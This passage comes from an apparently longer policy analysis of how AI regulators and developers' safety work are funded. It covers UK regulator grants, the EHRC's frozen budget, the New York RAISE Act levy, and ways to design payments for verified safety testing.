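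In October 2025 the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025), a government body that tries to remove regulatory obstacles to new technology, reported awards of £3.6 million from a "new" AI Capability Fund. It described the fund as helping regulators adopt tools such as AI to speed up approvals and make compliance less burdensome. The projects fit this description:

| Who runs the project | What the money pays for | Is it about supervising AI? |
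|---|---|---|
| Civil Aviation Authority | AI that analyses accident reports, and AI assistants that make it easier to approve drones | No, it uses AI to supervise aviation |
| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | An online library of digital rules for businesses | Only indirectly |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Groundwork for real-world testing of AI data-protection technology | Partly |
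| Ofgem, the energy regulator | An AI tool that speeds up funding for infrastructure | No |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | A sandbox for AI in nuclear installations | Yes, though the aim is faster deployment |
| Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles | Research to clarify the rules for off-road self-driving vehicles | Partly |

The library's £800,000 was 22% of the total. None of the projects clearly gives a regulator the means to test an advanced AI model.

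It is uncertain whether the £3.6 million is part of the £10 million. Both sums were for regulators' AI capability, and the awards came in the second of the two years planned in 2024. But the office calls its fund new and gives it a different purpose, and no public statement seems to connect the two. The new government may have scaled down the earlier promise, but this is a guess. At least £6.4 million of the original sum has no published destination, and this rises to the full £10 million if the new fund is separate.

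These sums are easy to confuse with those in other announcements. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* mentions £2.7 million to develop regulators' AI capability so that they can speed up commercialisation, which may be part of the £3.6 million. ITPro's *Government pioneers £10m fund for regulators that target public sector innovation* describes the earlier, separate £10 million first round of the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which went to 15 projects. The fund's fourth round awarded about £8.9 million in October 2025.

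Faster approvals could help safety a little by freeing specialists for harder cases. But approving drones sooner does not make a regulator better at finding faults in AI models, so the £3.6 million should not count in full as support for AI safety. In the equal-cost formula, the share that becomes extra safety work is low even if regulators divert none of the money, because the government chose another aim for it. The emphasis continued in January 2026, when the technology secretary asked 19 regulators for plans to enable safe innovation with AI, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

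### Duties without a budget

Special funds cannot make up for a regular budget that keeps shrinking. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the law against discrimination, including discrimination by AI systems. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. That was the minimum the commission needed for its legal duties in 2012, and she said the freeze was equivalent to a 35% cut.

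The commission would now need about £26.3 million a year to buy as much as it could in 2012, which is £9.2 million more than it receives. That gap is more than two and a half times what the AI Capability Fund awarded to all regulators together. Regulators told the committee that equality law already largely covers discrimination by AI, and that their enforcement is mostly reactive because they lack staff and money. Every regulator has a reason to ask for more money, but anyone can check that the commission's budget has not changed for 14 years.

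Irish bodies with new AI duties face a similar shortage. In July 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties surveyed all nine, whose powers were due to take effect in August 2026. None of the seven that replied had received extra resources or expected them soon, and the government had told some of them that it did not plan to provide any, according to the Law Society Gazette's *More resources needed for AI regulators* (2025). The government still had a year after the survey to provide them.

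Money is probably the right support to begin with for bodies like these. A free course would take staff away from existing cases, and they would return with no time for new ones. Guides and outside experts would become useful once somebody had the job of using them.

### One-off grants, core budgets and levies

The source of a regulator's money affects what it can do with it:

| Source | What it suits | Main weakness |
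|---|---|---|
| One-off grant | A database, a training programme or a trial of a new method | It runs out, so it cannot support permanent posts |
| Core budget | Permanent staff and unpredictable case work | Ministers can freeze it, and inflation then reduces its value |
| Fees for applications | Reviews that companies request | Complaints and surprise inspections bring in nothing |
| Levy on an industry | Continuous supervision of a known group of companies | It needs enough companies that can pay, and somebody to collect it |

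A short grant is an expensive way to employ a specialist. Suppose a regulator takes six months to recruit one, who then needs another six months to learn the job. A two-year grant would pay for a year and a half of salary and get one fully useful year. In the first ten years of a permanent post, the regulator would pay nine and a half years of salary for nine fully useful years. Good candidates may also turn down a job that lasts only eighteen months. A one-off grant is much better value when it buys something that stays useful after the grant ends, as long as the core budget covers upkeep.

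A levy can provide permanent funding, so that a regulator does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money. New York's RAISE Act includes one. The governor signed the act's final version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Under Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, large frontier developers pay proportionate shares that together cover all the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. A developer that does not pay its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the office that enforces the act can impose a penalty equal to the amount owed. A developer that fails to file the required disclosure statement faces a further penalty of $1,000 a day.

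The section does not specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and eight developers qualify. With equal shares, each would pay $1.25 million, or 0.25% of the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. If shares were proportional to revenue, the two or three biggest companies would probably pay most of the cost. Smaller frontier developers would pay nothing either way, although the office also has to handle their incident reports.

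The levy carries less risk of capture than the fees Gujarat's factories paid their auditors, because a developer cannot choose a more lenient office. Moving its headquarters would not exempt it, since the act covers frontier models that operate even partly in New York, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The amount of the levy also depends on the office's spending rather than on how it decides a case. Large developers can still lobby to keep the office small, and each has a strong interest in doing so because so few of them pay.

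The money is only for administering the act. It could probably pay for someone to explain the reporting rules to a small developer, but not for that developer's safety tests. New York legislators would have to widen the levy to make large companies pay for those tests as well.

A levy does not speed up hiring. In September 2026, just over three months before the act takes effect, the office appointed its first full-time employee, a deputy director, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Staff from the state's financial regulator had been preparing in the meantime, and the office expected more hires within months. A new centre at Binghamton University will help review developers' safety frameworks and evaluate advanced AI systems. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. The state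 should publish the donors' names, because any donors who invest in AI companies would have an interest in what the centre finds.

From 2028 the office must also publish an annual report on incidents and model safety, according to the New York State Senate's text of the act. If the report also showed what the office charged each developer and how it spent the money, other states could judge whether to copy the levy.

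### Paying developers for safety work

The recipient of a ring-fenced grant may spend it only on a named purpose. Britain's AI Assurance Innovation Fund works this way, though it does not fund developers' own safety work. Ring-fencing prevents a developer from spending the grant on advertising, but it does not stop the developer from moving its own safety budget elsewhere, as with the £300,000 grant. A funder can reduce this problem by requiring the developer to maintain its previous safety spending, or by paying for something the developer has never done, such as its first outside test.

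These conditions are easiest to enforce with a developer that has spent nothing on safety, because it has no existing safety budget to shift elsewhere. But such a developer may have little interest in the work and may drop it when the grant ends. The funder could offer a small grant first and renew it only if the developer has acted on the results of the first test.

Computing credits let a developer use a cloud provider's machines for free, up to a set value. A provider with idle machines might spend only £20,000 to supply credits with a list price of £50,000, so a comparison at equal cost should use the lower figure. But computing is often a minor part of the cost of testing. For the invented company with 40 employees, a specialist's pay was far higher than the cost of computing.

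Developers can also easily divert credits to training a more capable model, since training uses the same machines as testing. The provider could limit the credits to a locked environment that runs only approved tests, but a developer that would have run those tests anyway can use the computing time it saves for training. Credits seem most useful to a company that already employs a tester but cannot afford thorough tests, such as ones that give a model hundreds of attempts at each task.

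A funder can also pay only for results that an independent examiner has verified, but it then has to choose the right result. In Rwanda, USAID paid the training organisation according to attendance in the first three weeks. By that measure, 86% of the people offered a place took part, but McIntosh and Zeitlin report that 79% completed the first course, 69% the second and only 48% the third. Paying for completed courses would have given the organisation more reason to keep people until the end, although it might then have avoided recruiting those who seemed likely to leave.

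Paying an AI developer for a low score on a hacking test would be worse than paying nothing, because it would reward careless testing. The funder should pay for a competent test whatever the result, much as Gujarat's reformed system paid auditors for accuracy. It could pay separately when a developer keeps a promise to delay a release after a bad score, but it would need to check that the developer had planned to release the model.

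Some payments will go to developers that would have done the work anyway. Suppose ten developers can each earn £50,000 by passing an independent check of their testing, and the offer raises the number that pass from four to seven. The funder pays £350,000 for three additional passes, or about £117,000 each, so 43% of the money has bought extra safety work. That is better than the 30% assumed for an ordinary grant, but the examiner's fees would reduce the advantage.

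A small developer may also be unable to wait for the money if, for example, it has to pay its tester in March and the examiner doesn't confirm the work until December. The funder could pay 40% when the developer signs a contract with an approved tester, and the remaining 60% once the examiner has repeated a sample of the tests and confirmed that whoever decides on the release has seen the results.
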